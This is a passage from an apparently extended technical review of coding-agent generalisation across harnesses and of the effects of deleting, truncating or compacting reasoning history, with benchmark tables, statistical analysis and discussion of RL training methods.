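| SWE-Lego | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| SERA | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
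| Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
| Nebius | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

In 15 of the 16 cells, the fine-tuned model still beats its base model, and the one exception is the parser failure. The average gain is 23.7 points in OpenHands and 13.6 in the other three harnesses, so a little over half of it remains after the move. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands because its base model did so badly there. These results suggest that the fine-tuned model is usually a better choice than its base model, even in a harness it hasn't seen, but that a published score from the training harness is a poor predictor of the score elsewhere.

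A fine-tuned model's score can rise outside its training harness even as its advantage over the raw model shrinks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM, a model fine-tuned for SWE-agent, on writing methods for the Django web framework. Inside SWE-agent, the fine-tuned versions beat the raw model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 39.6 there with ten steps and 66.6 when it received the task directly, without a harness, but its advantage over the raw model disappeared. The 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 24.5 to 5.9 with the same change. As with renamed tools, interpreting these scores requires the untrained model as a control.

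Some models depend less on their harness. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 78.2 in SWE-agent, 77.8 in mini-swe-agent and 79.0 in OpenHands. So a minimal harness like mini-swe-agent doesn't by itself prevent high scores. Some of the spread among the smaller models probably reflects how much help they need from the harness, both before and after fine-tuning.

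### The same training in two harnesses

The four models in the first table had different developers, data and training methods. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, reported in *Orchard*. They used a stronger model to generate 12,000 successful trajectories in mini-swe-agent and another 12,000 in OpenHands, then fine-tuned one model on each set, using the same task source and training recipe for both. They tested both models in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified.

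| Training harness | Score in mini-swe-agent | Score in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

Each column compares two models in the same deployment harness, so the harness's difficulty cancels out. Training in a different harness lowered the score by 29.9 points in mini-swe-agent and 34.5 in OpenHands, in both cases more than half of what the model trained in the deployment harness scored.

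This loss is larger than most of those in the study by Thangarajah and colleagues, and here training in one harness may have lowered the score in another. The base model scored 22.0 in OpenHands, 3 points more than the model trained in mini-swe-agent. With 500 tasks, that difference is only a little over one standard error, so it isn't firm evidence that the training did harm. But training in mini-swe-agent didn't improve the OpenHands score, while training in OpenHands raised it by 31.5 points.

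The table gives only the share of issues fixed, so it can't show how many of the failures came from malformed calls and how many from bad decisions. Peng and colleagues did find malformed calls in another model, Scale-SWE. It scored 64.0 in its own harness, OpenHands, but in mini-swe-agent and in Moonshot AI's Kimi-CLI it produced no valid results at all. OpenSWE-32B wrote valid calls everywhere and still fell from a published 62.4 to 54.9 in mini-swe-agent and 3.6 in Kimi-CLI. (One table in *Orchard* lists the 62.4 under OpenHands and another lists it under SWE-agent, so the starting point of that fall is uncertain.)

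Peng and colleagues conclude that no set of trajectories from a single harness can produce an agent that generalises well. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since it covers only one base model, two harnesses and supervised fine-tuning. SWE-Lego was trained only on OpenHands trajectories but still scored 37.6 in mini-swe-agent, nearly 30 points above its base model.

### Some moves are easier than others

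The model trained in OpenHands kept about half of the matched score in mini-swe-agent, while the model trained in mini-swe-agent kept about a third in OpenHands. Peng and colleagues suggest that OpenHands trajectories, with their richer tools and more structured results, prepare a model better for a simple harness than trajectories from a simple harness prepare it for OpenHands.

Alibaba's developers also found that transfer between harnesses was asymmetric, but in their tests training on OpenHands trajectories transferred less well. They studied mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads large amounts of additional text and code. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, this stage included trajectories that one teacher model generated in six harnesses. When models were trained and tested in the same harness, performance rose steadily with the number of training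 tokens, but transfer to other harnesses remained limited. Models trained on OpenHands trajectories did poorly in SWE-agent, while those trained on SWE-agent trajectories did moderately well in OpenHands. The developers attribute this to OpenHands being highly specialised for software engineering.

Both results can be true, because SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are different programs despite their names. The explanations are harder to reconcile, because in one the richness of OpenHands makes its trajectories more useful in other harnesses, and in the other its specialisation makes them less useful. Too few pairs of harnesses have been tested for either explanation to give a reliable rule for choosing where to collect training data. The mid-training result suggests that developers can't rely on more data from the same harness to solve the problem.

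### Can a model write calls in an unfamiliar format?

Alibaba's developers also measured the format problem separately from the coding task. They built a benchmark from the prompt templates and tool schemas of several coding tools. These tools have different system instructions and use either JSON or some form of XML for tool calls. Each question tests whether the model follows the system prompt and writes a tool call in exactly the required format. The report doesn't name the five harnesses in its results.

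| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| 3 | 41.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Average | 49.3 | 69.9 | 85.4 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

GPT-5.2 wrote a correctly formatted tool call in only 14 percent of cases in one harness, and GLM-4.7 never did in another. Neither model is weak at coding, and GLM-4.7 fixed 70 to 74 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in all three harnesses where the same report tested it. A zero for format accuracy therefore doesn't mean a model is generally unable to use tools.

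Even a fairly low error rate per call can add up over a long task. If a model writes each call correctly with probability 0.93, and errors are independent, its chance of making 30 calls without a mistake is 0.93³⁰, or about 11 percent. Many harnesses return an error and let the agent try again, so one malformed call needn't ruin the task, but it uses up a step and adds an error to the history.

The benchmark is in-house, and outsiders can't repeat the test without knowing which harnesses it used. Alibaba also used feedback from its in-house benchmarks to improve Qwen3-Coder-Next and trained it on many tool templates, so the model's high score is not independent evidence. The other models' low scores are more informative, although some could be due to a quirk in how the benchmark presents tools to a particular model.

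### Is planning the missing skill?

Parsers and context limits can't explain the gradual losses. Thangarajah and colleagues propose that planning explains much of the rest. Because all four of their harnesses run the same basic loop of acting and observing, they reason that a model trained in one is able to work in the others but hasn't learned their planning conventions.

"Planning" has two senses here. Explicit planning means writing a plan before changing any code, as Claude Code and OpenCode expect. Implicit planning covers the agent's habits throughout the task, such as how it divides the work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and what it does after a failed step.

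In their first experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues changed only the plan. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general coding model, in Claude Code. It scored 42.8 without a plan and 48.2 with a plan it had written itself. The score rose to 49.2 with a plan from a much larger Qwen model, to between 54.2 and 56.0 with one from Claude Opus 4.5, and to 57.8 with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers point out that the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plan is larger than the 8.4 points SWE-Lego lost in Claude Code, so missing planning skills could account for much of such a loss.

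That inference is weak, because a good plan should help in any harness once a stronger model has spent up to 500 turns exploring the code and working out part of the solution. If unfamiliar planning conventions cause the gap between harnesses, a plan should help more where the agent does worse, and so narrow the gap. In a smaller test, two of the fine-tuned models wrote their own plans in both Claude Code and OpenCode. Nebius's model gained 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode, and Nex-N1 gained 2.0 and 1.8. The gap between the two harnesses therefore grew slightly, from 10.2 to 10.4 points for Nebius's model and from 24.6 to 24.8 for Nex-N1. Claude Code and OpenCode also both have a planning phase, so the lack of one can't explain why Nex-N1 does so much worse in OpenCode.

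### Teaching the conventions of one harness

In the second experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues tried to train the planning habits into the model. They needed trajectories from Claude Code, which is closed-source and normally works with Anthropic's models. Their tool, DCAS, intercepts each request from the harness, translates it into the format that a different model expects, and translates the reply back. The harness runs unmodified, and a logger records all the traffic, including the exact requests that the harness builds. The method did not work with OpenAI's Codex. Every request returned successfully, but the program stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a code change, so the researchers left it out.

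The researchers used DCAS to run GLM-4.7 in Claude Code on issues from a training set that excludes SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.7 first wrote a plan and then carried it out. The researchers kept only the attempts that fixed the issue, which left 576 trajectories. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on both the planning and execution phases, then tested the fine-tuned model in Claude Code and in two harnesses that the training data didn't include.

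| Harness | Base, no plan | Base, own plan | Fine-tuned, no plan | Fine-tuned, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training version) | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

The headline gains of 13.0 points in Claude Code, 3.4 in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent compare the last column with the first. They combine the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of asking for a plan, which also helps the base model. When both the base and fine-tuned models write a plan, fine-tuning adds 7.6 points in Claude Code, 2.0 in OpenCode and 5.2 in mini-swe-agent. When neither does, it adds 10.0, 1.6 and 3.8 points respectively.

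A score p measured on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.2 points for a score of 50 percent on 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is about 3.2 points. The gain in Claude Code is clear, at about four standard errors. The 7.0-point gain in mini-swe-agent is a little over two standard errors, but the like-for-like gains there are between one and two. The 3.4-point gain in OpenCode is about one standard error, and the like-for-like gains of 2.0 and 1.6 points are less than one.

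This calculation is probably too strict, because both versions attempted the same tasks. If fine-tuning fixed b issues that the base model missed and lost c issues that the base model had fixed, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In OpenCode, b − c is 17. If the two versions disagreed on 100 issues, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the gain of 3.4 points would still be inconclusive. If they disagreed on 60, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the gain would be more convincing. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares models task by task in this way on the same benchmark, with up to eight attempts at each task. Thangarajah and colleagues report one attempt per task and no intervals from such a comparison.

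Fine-tuning in Claude Code also widened the differences between harnesses. Without plans, the base model's scores varied by 10.6 points across harnesses, and it did best in OpenCode. After fine-tuning, the scores varied by 13.6 points, and the model did best in Claude Code. So some of what the model learned carried over to other harnesses, but more of it helped only in Claude Code. The fine-tuned model maintained its performance in a newer release of Claude Code with updated tool schemas, scoring 57.2 with its own plan. The researchers didn't run the base model in that release, so it's unclear how much of that score came from fine-tuning.

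The experiment used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which is not one of the models trained on OpenHands trajectories. It did not test whether training on the 576 Claude Code trajectories would raise the Claude Code scores of the models that had failed to transfer, SWE-Lego and Nebius's model.

### Other explanations for the gradual loss

A model trained only on data from the planning phase scored 53.8 in Claude Code without writing a plan, about the same as the model trained on both phases. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned the implicit conventions, since it couldn't benefit from a plan it never wrote. But the planning data held 14,162 model turns from 576 tasks, about 25 per task, and planning in Claude Code can involve a long search through the project. The model may therefore have learned Claude Code's message layout and ways of reading files, as well as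 anything specific to planning.

Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated planning, because tool schemas, parsers, turn management and context handling also change when an agent changes harness. They also lacked a control trained on execution alone. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model trained in several harnesses, explains that such controls are difficult because the parts of a production harness depend on each other too closely for researchers to vary just one.

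*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another coding model, divides the problem differently. It describes models that fail to produce readable calls when the tool format changes, models that do worse when the history is laid out differently, and models that rely on the harness to tell them when to reflect or stop. Only the last resembles Thangarajah and colleagues' implicit planning. On this view, planning is one of several habits an agent can learn from its harness, and different pairs of harnesses may expose different habits.

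### Do gains from reinforcement learning carry over?

The experiments above used supervised fine-tuning. Several studies from the second half of 2026 tested models trained with RL, and most found that the models kept at least part of the gain when moved to another harness.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained a model on coding tasks written by experts and tested it on six other benchmarks in three harnesses, two of which it had never used in training. The model improved in both unfamiliar harnesses, and its score rose on every benchmark, for example from 31.0 to 43.4 on DeepSWE and from 67.4 to 82.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The training made one pass through the tasks and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have largely preserved the model's existing skills in other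 harnesses.

Other studies report more mixed results. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, trained a model on everyday assistant tasks in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw, Codex and a simple agent loop. They report that training carries over between similar harnesses, but that some harnesses are much harder to learn than others. In *Harness-S* (2026), a small Qwen3.5 model still outperformed the alternatives when moved to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scored lower in both than in its training harness.

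The choice of training harness can also matter. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately in each of four harnesses, and the results varied. One of the trained models scored 35.8 in the family of harnesses used for training and 36.1 in Claude Code. These similar scores don't show that the whole gain from training transferred, because the base model might have scored higher in one setting than the other.

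Le and colleagues report the clearest negative result. They trained Qwen3-8B on trajectories from four harnesses and tested it in an unfamiliar fifth. There, two versions of RL changed the score by −0.03 and +0.13 points compared with the supervised model, and both confidence intervals included zero. But RL had added less than one point on average even in the four training harnesses, so there was little gain to transfer. The models fixed few issues in any harness, and for a model this weak, the choice of harness affected the score far more than training did. Averaged over all versions, including the untrained one, the score was 2.1 in Aider and 9.3 in OpenHands, while the versions' averages across harnesses were within one point of each other.

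Le and colleagues also counted how often the agents searched, edited and ran tests. In a given harness, these frequencies were about the same for the supervised and RL-trained models. They changed much more when the same model was moved to another harness.

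## What happens when part of the agent's history is removed or rewritten?

An agent's input can also change while the agent stays in one harness. During a task, the harness, the chat template or the model's server may delete part of the history or replace it with a summary. Reasoning traces are often removed or summarized because, in a long conversation, they can take up more of the input than the answers do.

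### How a template deletes reasoning mid-task

The default template for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, like Qwen3's, deletes reasoning from before the last user message. In an ordinary chat, this removes only the reasoning behind answers the user already has. But LMSYS points out that in a harness like Terminus-2, which sends terminal output as user messages, each new output moves the cut-off forward and erases more of the agent's reasoning.

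Suppose an agent in such a harness has to repair a failing test for a date parser.

1. The model reads the request. It reasons that the parser is probably at fault (r₁) and prints the parser's code (a₁). The harness returns the code (o₁).
2. The model reasons that the parser drops the time zone, and that a second file contains a copy of the same mistake (r₂). It edits the parser (a₂), and the harness confirms the edit (o₂).
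3. The model reasons about what to do next (r₃) and acts (a₃).

At step 3, the last user message is o₂, so the template has deleted r₁ and r₂. The model's input still contains its edit to the parser, but not its note about the second file.

A developer who later turns this attempt into a single training example could render the finished conversation with the same template, which keeps only r₃, or switch off the deletion, which keeps all three pieces of reasoning. Neither option reproduces what the model read and wrote at every step.

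| Step | What the model read before it acted | Training example with deletion on | Training example with deletion off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Same input, but a₁ follows without r₁ | Same |
| 2 | Request, a₁, o₁ | Same input, but a₂ follows without r₂ | Adds r₁ to the input |
| 3 | Request, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ | Same | Adds r₁ and r₂ to the input |

Training with deletion on teaches the model to issue its first two commands without thinking, while training with it off teaches the model to rely on notes it won't have in deployment. Making a separate training example from each step avoids both problems, as does using a harness that labels the command outputs as tool messages, which don't trigger the deletion.

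Miles, the RL framework that LMSYS describes, uses modified templates that never delete reasoning. Training inputs then match rollouts, but a model deployed with the original template will still receive shortened histories.

Reasoning can also disappear before it reaches the template. MiniMax (2025), the developer of the M2 models, found that many applications ran M2 without its earlier reasoning. It blamed OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions interface, which has no way to send reasoning back with the next request. Anthropic's interface allows this, but many applications that use it still leave the reasoning out.

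Providers also give conflicting advice about keeping a model's earlier reasoning. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI recommends carrying it forward, Google warns that results get worse without it, and DeepSeek advises discarding it. OpenAI encrypts its reasoning and ties it to its own service, so a router that moves a conversation from OpenAI to another company's model has to drop the reasoning.

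### What the deletion costs

MiniMax tested M2 with and without the reasoning from earlier rounds.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
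| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

MiniMax reports the BrowseComp difference as 40.1 percent, which is the gain relative to the lower score. Dropping the reasoning reduces the higher score by 29 percent. The SWE-bench Verified difference is 11 of 500 issues, which is less than one standard error if the two runs are independent, so it could be due to chance.

MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the same kind of test but gives no figures. It reports that keeping the reasoning consistently improved results, especially in deep search and software engineering. The earlier figures support the claim about search, but they show a smaller gain for software engineering than for any of the other four tests.

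Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a much larger effect on code when it removed reasoning traces from GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Performance on Cursor's in-house benchmark fell by 30 percent. Cursor contrasts this with the 3 percent loss OpenAI observed for the general model GPT-5 on SWE-bench, and concludes that Codex depends especially heavily on its earlier reasoning. It subsequently added alerts for missing traces.

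The comparison changes both the model and the benchmark, so it can't show that Codex depends more on earlier reasoning. SWE-bench may be a test where earlier reasoning matters little, since M2 lost little there too.

Li and colleagues ran eight open models on multi-turn tasks from BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark in which the user makes several requests in one session. In one condition, the model kept all its reasoning. In another, it kept only the reasoning it had written since the user's latest request.

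| Model | Success with reasoning kept | Success with earlier reasoning deleted | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | −51.3 (−55.3 to −47.2) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 | −16.5 (−20.1 to −13.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | −1.3 (−3.9 to +1.3) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | +0.1 (−4.1 to +4.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | +0.2 (−2.6 to +3.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 | +0.5 (−2.2 to +3.2) |
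| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 | +3.1 (+0.4 to +5.8) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | +3.9 (+2.9 to +5.1) |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, because the effect on the three 32-billion-parameter models ranged from almost no change to total collapse. After the deletion, Baichuan-M2 often made a call or two and then stopped. R1-Distill improved slightly, though it rarely succeeded with or without the deletion. When it lost only the reasoning from the first 40 percent of the session, the share of sessions in which it repeated an identical call rose from 16.8 to 66.4 percent.

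Qwen3's difference may be near zero simply because the model received the same input in both conditions. Li and colleagues rendered every condition through each model's official template, and Qwen3's template already deletes reasoning from before the latest request. Unless they modified the template, the near-zero difference is not evidence about the model. The Qwen3-14B result, whose interval just excludes zero, is weak evidence that the inputs did differ. In that case, Qwen3 could cope well because its developers trained it with the same deletion, but Li and colleagues didn't test any cause in training.

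*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping the full reasoning history improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3 to 5 percent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

### When an agent needs its old reasoning

A model that has lost its notes can often work out the same conclusions again from the rest of the history. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with a small file system in which some files are locked. The agent has to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked one. Occasional announcements report that a file's lock has changed without giving its new state, which the agent has to work out from the history. All commands and announcements stay in the input in every condition.

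When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 percent, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the input. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points, and the interval for this effect included zero. In episodes of sixteen turns instead of eight, keeping it lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent.

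An agent's earlier replies can also mislead it when they are out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 situations in which an earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked and a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if the harness had kept its earlier replies and in 10 if the harness had removed them. Reasoning just before acting made the model respond more to the new event, but it still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases when its earlier replies were kept.

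In this task, the agent can still see everything it needs, but it could not if a conclusion it needed existed only in the deleted reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 long tasks in coding, office work, security and the web. After each step, a second model scored every block of the agent's reasoning by how predictable its words were, and the harness deleted the most predictable 80 percent of blocks. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read 25.5 percent fewer input tokens.

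Wang and colleagues then checked where the agent's conclusions were recorded at each deletion. When a plan or result existed only in the reasoning, the agent rederived something, reasoned further or replanned in 67.3 percent of cases. When it also appeared in code, a file or a tool's output, the agent did so in 36.2 percent of cases. This is a correlation, since agents may write things down at easier moments, but the results of a controlled test were consistent with it. Deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, while clearing reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk left the final score unchanged.

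This could explain some of MiniMax's results. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in the files it edits, while an agent searching the web may record which leads it has ruled out only in its reasoning. It doesn't explain Cursor's 30 percent loss, which occurred in coding.

### The Claude Code bug

In spring 2026, an error in Claude Code deleted reasoning from real users' sessions for about two weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the product normally keeps earlier reasoning in the history, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. It also caches the processed input to make the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cache is gone and the server has to process the whole history again.

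On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume such a session. Claude Code was meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then keep the full history again. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using tools, even the reasoning for the current task was lost.

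Users reported that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and that it chose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the constant deletions caused this too, because each one changed the input and made the cached version useless.

The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests would include. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce. Two other changes reduced quality around the same time (a lower default reasoning effort and, later, a limit on the length of replies), so the complaints seemed to reflect a general, inconsistent decline.

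Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. It later had Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code along with the related repositories, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

### Missing information or an unfamiliar input?

When MiniMax deleted M2's earlier reasoning, the model lost information. It also received unfamiliar input, since MiniMax had trained it on trajectories that interleave reasoning with actions. Either change could lower the score, and the remedies differ. If the agent needs the information, the harness has to keep it. If the problem is only that the input is unfamiliar, a developer could train the model on shortened histories and still use fewer tokens.

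Training two models would separate the effects. Let S(i, j) be the score of a model trained on histories of type i and tested on histories of type j, where F means full and D means that earlier reasoning has been deleted. The usual ablation measures S(F, F) − S(F, D), which splits into two parts:

S(F, F) − S(F, D) = [S(F, F) − S(D, D)] + [S(D, D) − S(F, D)].

The first bracket measures how much the information helps when each model is tested on the kind of input it was trained on. The second measures how many points the model loses because the input is unfamiliar. M2 lost 12.6 points on BrowseComp. If a version trained without earlier reasoning scored 42 when tested without it, 2 points of that loss would be due to missing information and 10.6 to unfamiliar input. If that version scored 32, nearly all of the loss would be due to missing information. The fourth score, S(D, F), would show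 whether a model trained on shortened histories does worse when given a full one.

None of the ablations above includes a second model. The closest experiment seems to be in *Screenshots or Tools?*, where Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 vision model that operates a computer by clicking on the screen or calling text tools. To save tokens, they kept the last two screenshots instead of four and left out the screenshot after each successful tool call. Applying this rule to the existing model lowered its score on 309 tasks from 34.5 to 30.6.

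Fan and colleagues suspected that the model could do the tasks but wasn't used to the shortened input, so they trained it by RL under the same rule. In the same series of tests, the trained model scored 37.8 with fewer screenshots, while the model without this RL training scored 33.0 with all of them. The trained model's input cost was 53 percent of the other's.

Most of the improvement behind this apparent full recovery came from the 74 tasks used in training. On the other 235, the trained model was ahead by 0.8 points, which is within the noise, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery doesn't transfer to held-out tasks. They also trained a control model with the usual number of screenshots, and it reached 41.0, so RL helped under either screenshot rule. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, we would also need the control's score with fewer screenshots, which the main results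 don't include.

The best evidence that unfamiliarity explains the harm comes from 13 tasks that Fan and colleagues chose before training because shortened input hurt performance most on them. The gap between full and shortened input on these tasks started at 12.8 points, vanished after 30 training steps and later settled at about 4 to 5 points. The uncertainty is large because there are so few tasks, and the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

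### Truncation and compaction

A harness that runs out of context space has to shorten more than the reasoning, either by compaction or by truncation, which removes or shortens old messages. Using a sub-agent has a similar effect on the parent agent's history, because the sub-agent may work through a long task but only its final report enters that history.

Truncation does little harm if the agent can look the information up again, for example by rereading a file. *When the harness decides success* (2026) examines cases in which the agent can't, because the environment showed a fact only once or the agent worked it out along the way. As a countermeasure, the paper tests adding one sentence to the system prompt that invites the model to repeat in its visible replies anything it may need later.

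Shortening the history can still raise scores, even without special training. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that enters expenses into online forms. With its full history, the agent completed 71.0 percent of the itemisation tasks, and old snapshots of the forms led it to act on outdated information. Keeping only the last five tool calls raised the completion rate to 79.0 percent, but the agent sometimes stopped too early. Adding a short summary of earlier progress raised the rate to 91.6 percent and used only 3.4 percent more tokens than keeping the five calls alone.

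*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the control, the history grew until it reached the model's input limit, and then the run ended. In the treatment, the harness started shortening old tool results once the input reached half that limit. It kept the newest four results in full and only the beginning and end of earlier ones, with a lower length limit for older results. The model was a Qwen3.6 model with no special training for this format.

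| Input limit (tokens) | Tasks solved, full history | Tasks solved, shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The gain at the smallest limit also appeared in three other models, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53. But the shortening alone may not be responsible, because Lewis tested it only in combination with other measures. The treatment also detected when the agent was stuck in a loop and prompted it to try something else, and it corrected some faulty commands.

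The near-tie at the largest limit is weak evidence that a model can read shortened tool results without performing worse, because the treatment reduced the input per turn by only about 7 percent and so rarely removed much. The comparison at small limits does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar input, because without shortening, the agent often could not continue working.

MiniMax applies a harsher rule when it tests its models on web search. Once a task has used 30 percent of the maximum input, the harness drops all the model's replies and tool results so that the search can continue. Under this rule, M2.7 scored 77.8 on BrowseComp.

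### Why full logs don't prepare an agent for summaries

Trajectory fine-tuning on complete logs teaches a model to choose each action with every earlier step in its input. After compaction, the input instead contains the instructions, a summary of perhaps a hundred steps, and the few steps taken since. The agent has to rely on the summary for earlier work and identify when a missing detail needs looking up. Complete logs contain no examples of this or of writing a summary.

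The same gap arises in RL if rollouts end when they reach the input limit, so the model gets no practice with the later part of long tasks. MiniMax reports in *Forge*, a description of its RL system, that managing the history only at deployment caused a severe shift from the training distribution and lowered performance. The company moved history management into the RL rollouts so that the model trains on shortened histories. It says that performance improved noticeably but doesn't publish a comparison.

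### Learning from a rewritten history

Including compaction in RL creates a difficulty for the training algorithm. Many RL methods compare how likely each generated token is under the current model with how likely it was under the version that produced it:

ρₜ = π_new(xₜ | cₜ) / π_old(xₜ | cₜ).

Here xₜ is the token and cₜ is everything the model had read and written before it. The ratio makes sense only if both probabilities use the same cₜ, and even a one-token difference can matter. Compaction removes old steps that the model had read when it chose its early actions. If the trainer uses the final version of the conversation, it scores those actions against an input the model never received.

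Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends finding the last point where anything rewrote the history and treating everything up to that point as part of the prompt. The loss mask is 0 for the prompt and 1 only for tokens the model generated afterwards. This works for any kind of rewriting, whether the harness deleted reasoning, compacted the history or inserted a sub-agent's report.

However, it discards a lot of training signal. Suppose an agent writes 30,000 tokens and the harness compacts the history after every 8,000. The last compaction comes at 24,000, so the model learns from only the final 6,000 tokens, a fifth of what it wrote. Hugging Face warns that a long attempt can leave just a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands. In the date-parser example, where the template deleted reasoning after every terminal output, the model would learn from only r₃ and a₃. The mask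 also covers the summary, so the agent learns to act on summaries without learning to write better ones.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a way to keep the signal that would otherwise be lost. MiniMax stores each model call as a separate training sample containing the exact input and the model's output. The trainer handles every sample the same way, whether the input came from adding a message, cutting old ones or rewriting the whole history. Rewards still depend on the full attempt, so an action taken before a compaction can earn credit for a success long afterward.

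For a typical software task, training on each turn separately takes roughly ten times as much computation as training on one continuous sequence, according to LMSYS. MiniMax avoids much of this extra computation by processing the shared beginning of several samples only once, which it says can make training up to 40 times faster. Compaction should make this less effective, because samples from before and after it share less text.

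### Training an agent to summarise

*ReSum* (2025) periodically replaces a web-search agent's history with a summary, from which the agent continues, in both training and deployment. Agents trained with its RL method on only 1,000 questions rivalled open models trained on more than 10,000. According to the paper, agents trained with ordinary RL, without summaries, didn't learn to reason well from them. This supports the idea that reading a summary is a skill agents don't learn from full histories.

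ReSum can use a separate model to write the summaries. In SUPO, another method from 2025, the agent writes its own. *ContextPilot* (2026), which reproduces SUPO for comparison, explains that training improves the summaries together with the tool calls. In this reproduction, the agent summarises once its input reaches 28,500 tokens, 95 percent of the limit. A summary that leaves out something important makes the task more likely to fail, and the agent earns less reward for writing it. A loss mask that hides everything before the last rewrite would stop this reward from affecting how the agent writes summaries.

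The agent can also decide what to condense. *ACM* (2026) describes AgentFold, in which the agent chooses a stretch of past turns and replaces it with a structured record of what it explored, what it concluded and what remains open. Fan and colleagues mention Context-Folding as another method in which the agent can learn to manage its history. Such training may require a model that is already fairly capable. In a case study with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *ACM* reports that managing the history had a measurable effect only once an agent could sustain long attempts at hard tasks.

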